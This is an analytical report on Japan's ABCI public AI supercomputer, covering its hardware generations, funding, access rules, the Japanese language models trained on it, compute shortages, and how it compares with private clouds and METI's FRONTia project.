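# ABCI and Japan's sovereign AI strategy: public computing, scale and governance

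## ABCI and Japan's aim of building its own AI models

The AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure (ABCI) is a supercomputer for artificial intelligence in Kashiwa, near Tokyo. It belongs to the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research institute, and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) pays for it. Companies, universities and public bodies in Japan have bought time on it since August 2018. The OECD's *AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure 3.0 (ABCI 3.0)* (2026), an entry in a database of national AI policies, reports about 3,000 users so far. They include the developers of two Japanese language models, PLaMo and Swallow.

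People disagree about how much ABCI matters to Japan's effort to build its own AI. Supporters argue that shared public computing gave Japanese researchers and start-ups hardware and experience they could not have obtained alone, and that it led to domestic models. Critics argue that ABCI is too small for today's leading models and that larger programmes have overtaken it.

### From prototype to ABCI 3.0

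AIST began with a prototype, which the Japanese server maker NEC built in March 2017 from 50 servers holding 400 NVIDIA graphics processors, the chips on which most AI training runs. According to The Next Platform's trade-press article *AIST Taps HPE And Nvidia For Next-Gen AI Cloud Machine*, the prototype was meant to help find and fix problems in offering AI computing as a cloud service. Fujitsu won the contract for the full machine in autumn 2017, and ABCI 1.0 opened in August 2018 with 1,088 servers, or nodes. The prototype, ABCI 1.0 and the building together cost $172 million, including only about $10 million for the building. In May 2021, Fujitsu extended the machine into ABCI 2.0 by adding 120 nodes with newer chips and linking them to the old ones.

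ABCI 3.0 was a much bigger step. AIST began opening it in stages in November 2024 and had it in full operation in January 2025. It has 766 nodes with eight NVIDIA H200 chips each, 6,128 in all. The paper *ABCI 3.0* (Takano, Takizawa and colleagues, 2024), by AIST's engineers, gives the specifications of each generation. The speeds below are theoretical peaks for calculations on 16-bit numbers, a coarse format that is precise enough for most AI training. They are in petaflops (one petaflops is a million billion calculations per second, and a thousand petaflops make an exaflops).

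| Version | Start | NVIDIA chips | Number of chips | Peak 16-bit speed (petaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 2017 | P100 | 400 | 8.6 |
| ABCI 1.0 | 2018 | V100 | 4,352 | 550 |
| ABCI 2.0 (extension only) | 2021 | A100 | 960 | 300 |
| ABCI 3.0 | 2024 | H200 | 6,128 | 6,220 |

With the extension, the old machine reached about 850 petaflops, so ABCI 3.0 is roughly seven times faster at 16-bit precision. The number of chips rose by only 15 percent, from 5,312 to 6,128, so nearly all of the gain came from buying newer chips. ABCI's standing at any moment therefore depends heavily on how long ago AIST last bought new ones.

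The network matters almost as much as the chips because training a large model splits the work over hundreds of processors that must constantly exchange results, and a slow connection leaves them idle. Each ABCI 3.0 node therefore has eight fast network adapters, one for each H200. Takano and colleagues describe a layout with "full bisection bandwidth", which means that any two halves of the machine can exchange data at full speed. Traffic can enter the network at 12 times the rate of ABCI 2.0. Users with modest needs can use a single chip and leave the rest of the node to others.

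All of this fits into a room of 19 by 24 metres, about the size of a basketball court, according to AIST's 2025 display panel *ABCI 3.0*. The original building could supply 3.25 megawatts. AIST raised the electrical capacity to 6 megawatts for the new system, with 5.2 megawatts of cooling.

ABCI 3.0 has fallen in the world rankings since it entered them. The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers twice a year by how fast they solve a huge set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic, the precision that scientific simulation needs. ABCI 3.0 ranked 15th in June 2025 and 19th a year later, with 145.1 petaflops (Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2026). The HPL-MxP ranking allows less precise arithmetic, so it is closer to AI work. On that list, ABCI 3.0 was fourth in the world and first in Japan in June 2025. By June 2026 it was eighth, according to *スパコンランキングの結果概要* (2026), a summary of the rankings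 from Japan's science ministry, MEXT. CHIE-4, owned by the Japanese telecoms company SoftBank, was seventh.

A newer TOP500 list, published on 16 November 2026, had no change in the top ten and only 27 new systems, the fewest ever (TOP500, 2026), so ABCI 3.0's rank has probably changed little.

These ranks are a rough guide and can understate or overstate ABCI's standing. The core count in ABCI's TOP500 entry corresponds to 416 nodes, so AIST earned its score with just over half of the machine's 766 nodes. At the same speed per node, the whole machine would have reached about 267 petaflops, enough for 12th place in June 2026, though efficiency tends to drop as a run gets bigger. The list also covers only machines whose owners submit a result, and many of the largest commercial AI clusters are absent, so ABCI's 19th place on the TOP500 is not its world rank for AI.

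### Who pays, who owns and who sells

METI put about 36 billion yen ($232 million) into ABCI 3.0, and the OECD says the money came from the ministry's economic security fund. METI therefore bought the machine for economic security as well as for research.

ABCI 3.0 uses American hardware. HPE's *Hewlett Packard Enterprise to deliver AIST’s next-generation supercomputer, for generative AI* (2024) announced that the US company would build the system around NVIDIA's chips and network. Japanese firms had built every earlier version, so the loss of the contract was a setback for Fujitsu, but ABCI already relied on NVIDIA, which supplied the AI processors for all four generations. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of NVIDIA, which sells AI infrastructure, said in HPE's announcement that "every nation needs its own AI infrastructure".

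AIST owns ABCI, but its commercial arm, AIST Solutions, took over the customer service in April 2024. AIST Solutions' terms of use, *共用高性能計算機ABCI利用約款* (2024), require a customer to be a company registered in Japan, a Japanese university or public body, a non-profit, or another organisation with its main office in the country. Individual users must normally live in Japan, and export-control law governs the exceptions. The work must be research, development, evaluation or training people in those skills. The terms do not restrict who owns the company, so the Japanese subsidiary of a foreign firm appears able to apply. The user generally keeps the intellectual property.

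Customers pay with ABCI points, which they buy in advance, at least 1,000 at a time. Each job uses up points, and access stops when the balance reaches zero. AIST Solutions sets the price of a point each year and gives no refunds. Ordinary points expire at 5 p.m. on 30 March, the day before the Japanese fiscal year ends. From October, the company may also limit further purchases according to how much a group has used so far, which presumably discourages hoarding and a rush in March. The system suits a university laboratory with an annual budget better than a start-up whose training run is delayed by a month. Customers who need more certainty can reserve part of the machine under a multi-year contract, which lets their points carry over from one year to the next.

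Japan has other public supercomputers besides ABCI, at least one of which ranks higher on the TOP500. Two ministries buy AI supercomputers, each for a different institute. ABCI is bought with industry in mind, while the science ministry, MEXT, funds machines for science at RIKEN, the national research institute for the natural sciences. The best known of these, Fugaku in Kobe, went into service in 2020 and still placed ninth in June 2026. Fugaku has no graphics processors and RIKEN did not design it mainly for AI, but RIKEN is moving toward both. Its ROQUO machine, new to the June 2026 list, uses NVIDIA's GB200 chips, and HPCwire Japan, a trade news site, carried a RIKEN procurement notice of 17 November 2026 for a further supercomputer, meant for "AI for Science". MEXT is also responsible for Fugaku's successor.

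### Why Japan wants its own models

Sovereign AI means a country's ability to build, choose and run AI without depending too heavily on any one foreign country or company. It need not mean making everything at home, and in Japan's version it clearly does not. The Cabinet Office of Japan's *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), which the government drew up in July under the AI Promotion Act, sets out current policy. Its aim is to "secure strategic autonomy and strategic indispensability" and so establish "open 'AI Sovereignty'".

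In the plan, autonomy means avoiding "excessive dependence on any particular country or company" at each layer, from chips and data centres up to models and applications, and being able to keep systems running through a disruption. Indispensability means that Japan should make things other countries cannot easily do without, such as semiconductor materials and equipment. The Cabinet Office seems to use "open" to mean that Japan will divide the work with like-minded countries and keep its systems compatible with theirs.

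The plan gives the example of GENAI, the government's internal AI service for some 180,000 employees. The Cabinet Office presents it as an embodiment of AI sovereignty because the state can choose and run its tools without relying too much on one operator or one model. GENAI is to include Japanese models, but what makes it sovereign is the state's ability to choose. By that standard, a Japanese foundation model (a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses) is worth having if it is good enough to switch to, even if it doesn't beat the best American one.

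The oldest argument for Japan building its own models, despite the expense, is language and culture. Developers of the leading foreign models train them largely on English text, and a model that writes fluent Japanese may still get Japanese law, manners or history wrong. Japan's Cabinet Office wants more high-quality Japanese data and models that reflect the country's culture and customs. This argument probably weakens more than the others as foreign models improve.

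The argument about security of supply has held up better. The plan singles out government, defence and critical infrastructure as areas where Japan needs more autonomy. A ministry that relies on a foreign company's model loses access if the company or its government withdraws it. ABCI still depends on a foreign supplier, but if NVIDIA stopped selling to Japan, the effect would not be felt until the next upgrade. The 6,128 NVIDIA chips in Kashiwa would keep working, as would any models Japanese developers had already trained on them.

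The government thinks industrial data is where Japan can win. Japanese factories, shipyards and materials companies hold much know-how that never reached the internet, a lot of it in the heads of ageing workers. The Cabinet Office wants to use this to build "vertical AI", meaning systems for one industry, and "physical AI", which controls robots and other machines. Companies may be reluctant to give such data to a foreign developer, and the plan lists the leakage of trade secrets overseas among the risks. A model trained in Japan, on a machine that a public institute owns, gives them another option.

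The last reason is Japan's trade deficit in digital services. Japan buys far more cloud computing, software and online advertising from abroad than it sells, and every subscription to a foreign model adds to the deficit. Domestic models would keep some of this spending in Japan, though not the part that goes on imported chips.

None of this makes success likely by itself. Japan's Cabinet Office acknowledges that by 2025 the country had fallen further behind other growing economies in both AI use and private AI investment.

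### A narrower job for ABCI

When ABCI opened, a general service for everyone made sense because few Japanese researchers had anywhere else to go for AI computing on this scale. By late 2024, ABCI's own engineers no longer thought this approach made sense. Takano and colleagues called the first two versions very successful, but concluded that "the role of ABCI must be shifted" because the machine could not meet the demand for generative AI quickly enough and commercial cloud companies in Japan were growing with help from government investment.

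They gave it the narrower job of supporting AI start-ups and difficult research that meets a national need, with sovereign AI as the example. They also looked beyond text to models that learn from images, sound and sensor readings in places such as factories and transport systems. The government is now counting on the same industrial data.

ABCI had capped the number of nodes and the total computing (nodes multiplied by time) that one job could use, as well as the length of reservations. Such caps keep the queue moving for hundreds of small users, but they make it nearly impossible to train a large model, which needs many nodes for weeks. AIST planned to relax all of these limits on ABCI 3.0 and to run programmes that support selected projects. The OECD notes that AIST also wants to share what it has learned with domestic cloud providers to help them compete in the data-centre market. A private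 operator would be unlikely to help its rivals in this way, but it is sensible for a public institute that wants to reduce reliance on its own services.

Looser limits do not, however, increase the number of chips. By May 2025 more than 60 projects on foundation models and related systems were already active under the "Accelerated Use" programme. If AIST had divided the whole machine equally among 60 of them, leaving nothing for other users, each would have had about 13 nodes, or roughly 100 chips. A project can get much more than that only because others are waiting or have finished, so the choice of projects matters much more than it did when ABCI was open to anyone.

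## The case that shared public computing builds Japanese capability

Supporters of ABCI point out that few Japanese teams can buy the hundreds of processors needed to train a large model, a job they may do once a year. Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company, had this problem in 2023 even though it owned two supercomputers. Its first large language model, PLaMo-13B, needed far more processors than anything it had trained before, and the company wrote in its account of the project that its own machines "were not enough". It trained the model on 480 NVIDIA A100 chips at ABCI, half of the 960 that ABCI then had.

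If a company with its own supercomputers was short of computing power, a university laboratory had little chance of getting enough. Supporters also claim that engineers who learn to train models on ABCI go on to run larger projects elsewhere.

### How a project gets a large block of nodes

ABCI's usual caps on job size ruled out models like PLaMo, so in 2023 AIST introduced a support programme for language models that let selected teams reserve many nodes at once. The teams paid for this access. According to the programme's ABCI page, AIST "never grants free ABCI points" under it, whereas winners of an older scheme, the ABCI Grand Challenge, had received free time.

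The 2024 round covered images and sound as well as text. According to ABCI's *Large Generative AI Development Support Program*, AIST set aside 120 nodes with A100 chips for up to 140 days and chose six projects. The largest allocation, 36 nodes for 140 days, went to an AIST project to adapt existing models to Japanese. ELYZA, a language-model developer and the only company on the list, got 40 nodes for 70 days. AIST's own teams received a little over half of the node-days awarded, and ELYZA about a fifth. Public bodies paid a third less than companies. This is much stronger evidence that ABCI serves public research than that it serves start-ups.

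On ABCI 3.0, the main route for model builders is the Accelerated Use programme, also called Accelerated Development Use. In January 2026, AIST announced an addition for the biggest users, the Frontier AI Development Support Program. Under ABCI's *Advance Notice*, a project must reserve at least 32 nodes for at least 90 consecutive days between July 2026 and March 2027. Those 32 nodes contain 256 H200 chips, about 4 percent of the machine. In return, the project gets a 15 percent discount, which lowers the price from 270 points per node per day to 229.5. The smallest reservation would cost about 661,000 points.

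It is unclear whether this programme ever opened. The notice left the application date "to be determined", and AIST does not appear to have published a date or a list of winners since. A project must start by the end of December 2026 to fit in 90 days before the period closes.

### Models trained from scratch

Some developers use ABCI to train a model from scratch, so that they can choose all of its training data. Others use continual pre-training, which means taking a finished foreign model and training it further, largely on Japanese text. The table lists the main language models trained wholly or partly on ABCI. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the number of parameters is a rough measure of its size.

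| Model | Developer | Starting point | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLaMo-13B (2023) | Preferred Networks | From scratch | 13 billion |
| Unnamed Japanese model (2025–26) | NICT | From scratch | 208 billion |
| PLaMo-3-NICT (2025–26) | NICT and Preferred Networks | From scratch | 2, 8 and 31 billion |
| LLM-jp-4 (2026) | NII | From scratch | 8.6 and 32 billion |
| Qwen3 Swallow (2026) | Institute of Science Tokyo and AIST | Alibaba's Qwen3 | 8, 30 and 32 billion |
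| GPT-OSS Swallow (2026) | Institute of Science Tokyo and AIST | OpenAI's GPT-OSS | 20 and 120 billion |

Training a model from scratch takes far more computing than continual pre-training. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) of text. The National Institute of Informatics (NII) trained the smaller LLM-jp-4 model on about 11.7 trillion tokens, while the Swallow team trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 on another 200 billion. By that rule, LLM-jp-4 took roughly 16 times as much computing, even though it has fewer parameters than Qwen3. If the chips ran at 40 percent of their peak speed, about what Preferred Networks managed in 2023, 256 H200s would need a little over two months for LLM-jp-4 and about four days for Swallow's continual pre-training. So the smallest Frontier reservation is enough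 to train roughly one small model from scratch.

PLaMo-13B was a respectable start, with performance in Japanese comparable to that of other Japanese models of the time. But although 88 percent of its training text was English, it only matched the English performance of the version of Meta's Llama 2 with half as many parameters.

The largest model in the table belongs to the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), which worked up to it in stages. In the 2024 round, NICT had 32 nodes for 100 days to test data and training settings. According to ABCI's *LLMの事前学習のための学習環境の構築や環境検証のための小規模なモデルの開発*, it moved to ABCI 3.0 early in 2025 and built 8- and 16-billion-parameter models to check the software, speed and data mix. It then trained the 208-billion-parameter model on Japanese data, largely from its own collection of web pages. NICT's ABCI report on that project,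 *世界最大級の高品質な日本語データを用いた日本文化、アイデンティティーに忠実なLLMの構築*, includes no test scores, so the model is evidence that a Japanese institute can train at this size but not that the result is good.

NICT and Preferred Networks also used ABCI to develop the PLaMo-3-NICT models, which anyone can download. Preferred Networks then built its commercial model, PLaMo 3.0 Prime, on them. How much credit ABCI deserves for Prime is debatable. In its report to ABCI, NICT describes Prime as the company's own work and not a direct result of the project. In *PLaMo 3.0 Prime β版をリリースしました*, the company's announcement of the March 2026 test version, Imamura says that Preferred Networks made heavy use of its own computers. He also credits data from NICT and work funded by GENIAC, the programme through which METI subsidises computing for model developers.

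Prime is competitive in Japanese, at least on the company's own tests. The test version beat two open foreign models, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at following detailed instructions in Japanese and English. It equalled or beat them on Japanese MT-Bench, in which another AI model grades conversational answers. It was well behind both in competition mathematics, graduate-level science and tasks that require several software tools in turn. It also reasoned mainly in English, which Imamura attributes to the training data. The full version came out on 22 June 2026 (Morishige, 2026, *I tried PLaMo 3.0 Prime*).

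LLM-jp-4 is easier to credit to ABCI because NII names no other machine. NII's *Release of New Japanese LLMs* reports that the larger LLM-jp-4 model scored 7.82 out of 10 on Japanese MT-Bench, against 7.29 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 7.33 for gpt-oss-20b. In a broader test on 42 datasets, LLM-jp-4 was about level with gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B in Japanese. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other two are small models, so these results put NII well behind the best foreign models. NII plans a version with 332 billion parameters by March 2027.

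NII trained both versions of LLM-jp-4 from scratch, but they follow foreign designs, Llama 2 and Qwen3, and only about 700 billion of the 19.5 trillion tokens that NII collected for pre-training were Japanese. Training from scratch gave NII control over the data, and it chose sources that outsiders can also obtain, so other researchers can inspect what went into the models.

### Swallow and the cheaper route

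The Swallow team, from two laboratories at the Institute of Science Tokyo and from AIST, builds on models whose initial training, the most expensive step, foreign companies have already paid for. Swallow LLM describes how the team's first models, in 2023, extended Llama 2 with extra Japanese characters and text. The team has since moved to newer starting models as foreign companies released them.

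Swallow LLM's *GPT-OSS Swallow* (2026) describes the current method. The team trained OpenAI's model on 400 billion more tokens, nearly half of them from Japanese web pages, then on worked examples of reasoning, and finally on mathematics problems with rewards for correct answers. In February 2026, the 120-billion-parameter version had the highest average score on Japanese tasks of any open model its size or smaller. It scored 11.4 points higher than OpenAI's original on JamC-QA, a test of knowledge about Japan, but 8.6 points lower on a set of hard science questions in English. The team has not yet explained the drop.

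On Japanese MT-Bench, this Swallow model scored 0.916 out of 1, ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 0.906 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Thinking at 0.897. The team warns that the top models are now hard to tell apart on this test, and both foreign models date from 2025, so the scores don't show that Swallow is the better model.

Swallow LLM's *Qwen3 Swallow* (2026) allows a cleaner comparison, because Alibaba and the Swallow team each completed the same unfinished 8-billion-parameter model. The Swallow version scored 4.6 points higher on knowledge about Japan and 3.8 points higher on hard science questions in Japanese, but no better in English. The team also tested its model after each stage and found that the knowledge of Japan came mainly from continual pre-training and changed little afterwards. This is fairly good evidence that extra computing improves a model's Japanese capability specifically,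 though the gain is a few points. Some of the gain is due to TSUBAME4.0, the institute's own supercomputer, which the team used alongside ABCI.

Whether Swallow counts as sovereign AI depends on which threat Japan is guarding against. OpenAI and Alibaba released the models Swallow builds on for anyone to download and run, and they cannot take back the copies Japan already holds. But they could stop releasing new ones, and then only developers who can train models from scratch could carry on.

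The cheaper route of adapting an existing model is enough for many uses. Sakura Internet, a cloud company, reported to ABCI that it wanted a medical model hospitals could use without sending patient data outside, and that the Institute of Science Tokyo's team built medical versions of Qwen3 and GPT-OSS Swallow for it on ABCI.

### What the users learned

PLaMo-13B was Preferred Networks' first attempt at training on this scale, and its engineers had to solve problems that do not arise on a small machine. They changed how the chips shared the model so that some of the traffic stayed inside each node. They also compressed some of the data exchanged between chips to a quarter of its size, and wrote their own code for two common operations, which cut training time by about 10 percent. Training reached 41 percent of the chips' theoretical speed, against 46.5 percent for Meta's LLaMA-65B. The company's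 next big model, PLaMo-100B, had 100 billion parameters and came out of GENIAC's first round, as Preferred Networks announced in October 2024.

NII similarly tried out a 175-billion-parameter model on ABCI under the 2023 programme before training one of about 172 billion parameters elsewhere. ELYZA also won places in both ABCI's 2024 round and GENIAC, according to METI's *PLAYER SELECTION*. This fits the claim that ABCI prepares teams for larger projects. But these teams were already strong, and METI might have chosen them without their ABCI experience, and nobody seems to have tracked the individual engineers over time.

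ABCI also supports research that advances knowledge without producing a model to sell. In ABCI's *LLM構築の効率化に資する内部挙動分析と計算コスト削減法の確立*, a Tohoku University group found that language models change their internal representation abruptly near the last layer, which suggests that they make poor use of the middle layers. The group devised a training penalty that reduced this jump and improved its test models' performance. Such research requires training the same model repeatedly under different conditions, which is hard to fund from an ordinary university grant.

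NII offers apparently direct evidence that computing helps. Between November 2025 and March 2026, it ran a contest in which teams adapted LLM-jp models. Some of the teams that wanted ABCI time received it. In the school mathematics task, the top three teams, all of which had ABCI time, scored 92.3, 84.7 and 82.9 percent. Another team with ABCI time won first place in a separate free-form task with a speech model. In its report to ABCI on the contest, NII concludes that providing computing is an effective way to improve models.

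The contest cannot show this, because teams decided for themselves whether to ask for computing. Those that asked were probably more ambitious or more experienced, and might have won on weaker hardware. In the mathematics task, NII also gave computing only to teams in the open track, so its effect cannot be separated from other differences between the open and closed tracks. First and third place were more than nine points apart even though both teams had ABCI time, so part of that gap must have another cause. NII attributes the winner's result to careful data selection and filtering, and to distillation, in which a model learns from another model's output. Allocating ABCI time by lottery among the teams that asked would have given much better evidence.

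### Two years of shortage

ABCI 3.0's operators began rationing it barely seven months after it entered full operation. From 21 August 2025, new groups could buy at most 2,000 points, enough for about a week on a single node at the 2026 reservation price. Existing users had to spend more than half of their points before they could buy more. The terms of use normally allow such limits only from October. In its August 2025 notice, ABCI attributed the unexpected demand "primarily" to the public sector and referred users who could not get enough time to domestic cloud companies. Sales of points and applications from new groups both ended on 30 September, halfway through the fiscal year, according to ABCI's notice on the closure (2025).

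The next year was similar. Service resumed on 30 April 2026, at first only for continuing users, and new groups could not apply until 30 June. ABCI (2026) warned that points would again be capped, and on 30 October it posted a notice ending sales for the year.

A medical-AI group at AIST itself was among those affected. It had planned to build and test models that help doctors make diagnoses, but it could not buy the additional points it needed and ran no new experiments in fiscal 2025. The group reported to ABCI that two other groups did use the training data it had stored on the machine.

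Supporters can fairly cite the sell-out as evidence of ABCI's value, since users were paying and few people would buy points that expire in March without a use in mind. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because AIST sets a fixed price, and if that price is below what a commercial cloud charges, the points will sell out however useful the machine is. The operators were also counting points that users held, not chips in use, and users who expect a shortage tend to buy early. Monthly figures on how much of the machine was running would help to settle this.

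The evidence that supply is inadequate is stronger, mainly because the shortage recurred. A bad forecast could explain the 2025 shortage, but in 2026 the operators knew what to expect, limited purchases from the start and still stopped selling in the autumn. Newcomers are affected most, since a start-up that forms in October cannot join until the next fiscal year, and in 2026 that meant waiting until the end of June. ABCI can therefore be valuable to the public institutes that already use it while failing the start-ups it is supposed to support.

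### Whether the models would exist anyway

Sceptics reply that Japanese developers would have trained these models on commercial clouds if ABCI had not existed. No one has tested this directly, but several teams have worked both on ABCI and on other systems.

NII's 172-billion-parameter model is the sceptics' strongest example. *A Fully Open Large Language Model with Approximately 172 Billion Parameters* reports that, after the trial on ABCI, NII trained the model on Google's cloud and then on Sakura Internet's. The Swallow team likewise trained *Gemma-2-Llama Swallow* (2025) with support from a Google programme that gives researchers access to its AI chips. Both teams evidently had the skill to move to other systems. Preferred Networks also did at least part of the work on PLaMo-100B and PLaMo 3.0 Prime without ABCI.

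But no public research team in these cases paid a commercial price out of its own budget. METI paid for NII's time on Google's cloud through GENIAC, and the science ministry paid for its time on Sakura Internet's. Google supported Swallow. The evidence therefore suggests that other subsidised computing could replace ABCI, not that the market would have provided the computing without subsidy. If the state will pay either way, the choice is between owning a machine and renting one.

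Teams without a sponsor are probably in a different position. AIST's medical group stopped its experiments in a year when ABCI's operators were openly directing users to domestic clouds, and presumably it had no budget for them. This is only one case, but it is the closest thing to a direct observation of what happens when a research group loses access to ABCI. Preferred Networks' situation in 2023 is harder to judge. It could perhaps have rented 480 chips from a foreign cloud, but companies everywhere were competing for them, and METI had not yet launched GENIAC to help pay for them.

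## The case that ABCI is too small and no longer central

Critics can accept that Japanese teams learned to train models on ABCI and still think it is no longer central. The leading American companies now work at a scale ABCI cannot approach, and METI has committed far more money to private clouds and to a new national project than it spent on ABCI 3.0.

### The gap with the largest sites

The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of the world's largest AI data centres from satellite images, permits and other evidence. It measures size by IT power, which is the electricity the computing hardware can draw, and by H100-equivalents, which is the number of NVIDIA H100 chips that would match a site's peak speed. ABCI's H200 chips have more memory than the H100 but about the same peak speed, so ABCI 3.0 counts as roughly 6,100 H100-equivalents.

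| Site | Owner | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents | Multiple of ABCI 3.0 (by chips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 241 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 166 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 133 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 126 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 125 |
| ABCI 3.0 | AIST | about 5 | about 6,100 | 1 |

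The 6 megawatts usually quoted for ABCI covers the whole facility, including cooling, so it is not directly comparable with IT power. According to AIST's display panel, the facility uses less than 1.15 times as much power in total as its computers do, which implies about 5.2 megawatts of IT power at full capacity. By either measure, Colossus 2 is about 240 times the size of ABCI.

These estimates are rough, but the likely error would hardly matter here. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80 percent of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The figures also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts in September and again on 6 November, and has since raised the estimate by 300 megawatts, which is 50 times what ABCI's building can supply.

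The gap has widened since AIST began opening ABCI 3.0 in November 2024, when the largest site had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, 16 times as many as ABCI. Epoch AI calculates that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. ABCI has stayed the same size. AIST has bought new chips about every three years, and at that pace of doubling, the largest site grows 35-fold between purchases.

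ABCI is no longer the largest AI machine in Japan. *モバイルネットワークのソフトウェア化とAI-RAN戦略* (Wakikawa, 2026), a presentation by SoftBank's chief technology officer, lists two of the company's clusters, one of 4,000 NVIDIA B200 chips that opened in July 2025 and one of 1,224 GB200 chips that followed in December. Each of these chips is more than twice as fast as one of ABCI's H200s at 16-bit precision, so the two clusters together have about double ABCI's speed. SoftBank is also planning data centres of about 250 megawatts in Sakai, near Osaka, and 300 megawatts in Tomakomai, Hokkaido.

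ABCI's defenders can fairly reply that it was not built to match the hyperscalers, companies such as Google and Microsoft that run very large data centres. Hyperscalers use much of their capacity to run finished models for customers, and may split a site among many jobs, so it is fairer to compare the models ABCI could train with those others have trained.

### What ABCI could train in three months

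The number of operations in a training run is the machine's peak speed, multiplied by the share of that speed it achieves in practice and by the length of the run in seconds. Takano and colleagues give ABCI 3.0 a peak of 6.22 exaflops at 16-bit precision. If the whole machine ran at 40 percent of its peak for 90 days, the total would be:

6.22 × 10^18 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.9 × 10^25 operations

The smallest reservation under ABCI's frontier programme, 32 of the 766 nodes, would yield about 8 × 10^23 operations over the same period.

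Forty percent of peak speed is a slightly low estimate for language models. *ABCI3.0上でのマルチモーダル事前学習のための共通基盤開発* reports that Yokota's group at the Institute of Science Tokyo could train them on ABCI 3.0 at 440 to 500 teraflops per chip, or 43 to 49 percent of peak. But models that handle images as well as text trained at a fifth to a third of that speed. At those rates, 90 days on the whole machine would yield only about 4 to 8 × 10^24 operations. Yokota attributes the gap largely to software, so it may shrink, but Japan is now betting on this kind of model.

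Outside estimates put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. ABCI could match that run only if AIST shut out every other user for three months. Training methods have improved, so the same computing would now produce a better model than GPT-4, but the leading companies have these methods too, and far more computing. If Colossus 2 ran one job for 90 days at the same 40 percent, it would perform about 4.5 × 10^27 operations, more than 5,000 times the smallest frontier reservation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that, if trends hold, the largest training run could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents by about late 2027, some 400 times as many as ABCI has.

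So ABCI cannot produce a leading general-purpose model, even with looser limits on job size. It can still train small models from scratch and adapt larger ones, as most of its users do.

### METI's turn to private clouds

METI has approved up to 72.5 billion yen in subsidies, twice what it spent on ABCI 3.0, for five projects in which private firms rent out AI chips as a cloud service. Sakura Internet can receive up to 50.1 billion yen, the telecoms company KDDI 10.2 billion, Highreso and its subsidiary 7.7 billion, RUTILEA and AI Fukushima 2.6 billion, and GMO Internet 1.9 billion. The OECD's database entry *METI Subsidies for AI Computational Resources under the Economic Security Promotion Act* (2026) explains that METI is funding the projects because Japanese companies hold only about 30 percent of the country's market for basic cloud services. AIST's role is to join a study group with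 the recipients on the future of AI computing in Japan.

METI also supports demand for private computing through GENIAC, which has run in cycles of about six months since February 2024. METI's *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026) announced the fourth group of winners in June. The selected developers choose a supplier and agree a price, and the state subsidises the bill.

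Hardly anyone in Japan seems to argue openly that the state should not own AI computers. But METI's spending suggests it prefers to subsidise other owners when it wants more capacity. A subsidised developer can move to newer chips each cycle, whereas ABCI's users must wait for AIST's next purchase. The drawback is that subsidies go to the projects METI selects, while a university group with a small budget can buy ABCI points until they run out.

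### Whether GENIAC money can pay for ABCI

GENIAC's developers probably cannot spend their grants on ABCI. In its instructions for cycle 3, METI barred them from obtaining computing from "academic institutions and the like", which it defined as national and public research institutes, national universities and equivalent bodies. METI repeated the rule verbatim for cycle 4.

AIST is a national research institute, so the rule would clearly apply if it sold ABCI time itself. It did so until the spring of 2024, and under its earlier terms of use customers signed a contract with the institute. Since April 2024 they have signed with AIST Solutions, a company that acts as AIST's commercial arm. A developer could therefore argue that it was buying from a private supplier, but this looks weak because AIST still owns the machine and METI could treat AIST Solutions as an "equivalent body". The instructions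 do not mention ABCI or AIST Solutions, so only METI can settle the point.

It is unclear whether cycles 1 and 2 had the same rule. NII used Google's cloud in the first cycle, but that shows only that commercial clouds were allowed.

METI does not explain the ban. The most likely reason is that it has already paid for ABCI and does not want to subsidise the same computing twice. A practical argument for the ban is that ABCI sells out every year and GENIAC's developers would make the shortage worse. But the ban means that METI's main programme for model developers directs them away from METI's own AI supercomputer. Developers can use ABCI before or after a GENIAC project, or pay for it with other money, so they can prepare for GENIAC on ABCI but probably cannot do the GENIAC work itself there.

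### FRONTia and Noetra

The biggest change came in 2026 with the FRONTia project, METI's programme to develop a Japanese foundation model for robots and other physical AI. The model is to be multimodal, handling text, images, video, sound and measurements of the physical world. METI is providing 387.3 billion yen in the first year, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project*, and about one trillion yen over five years. The first year's funding is nearly 11 times what METI spent on ABCI 3.0.

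NEDO, the public agency that runs METI's technology funding, justifies the state's spending in its *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画* by arguing that a competitive model needs more chips than private Japanese companies could afford alone. This is also the best official argument that ABCI is too small, although NEDO does not make the comparison with ABCI.

Noetra, a company whose core members are SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda, develops the model, and AIST leads a separate "exploratory track" of research meant to improve later versions. NEDO's *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」の公募要領* (2026) required bidders to cover both parts in a single proposal. The first contract runs to March 2028, and reviewers decide every year whether the project should continue, so the full trillion yen is not guaranteed.

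Noetra's planned computing site would be far larger than ABCI. NVIDIA (2026) announced that the site would have 27,500 Rubin chips and 140 megawatts of capacity. Construction is due to start in April 2027 and operation in June 2028. IDC's *Japan’s National AI Infrastructure* (2026), by the analyst Shinya Kato, estimates that the site's theoretical speed at 8-bit precision would be at least 30 times that of ABCI 3.0.

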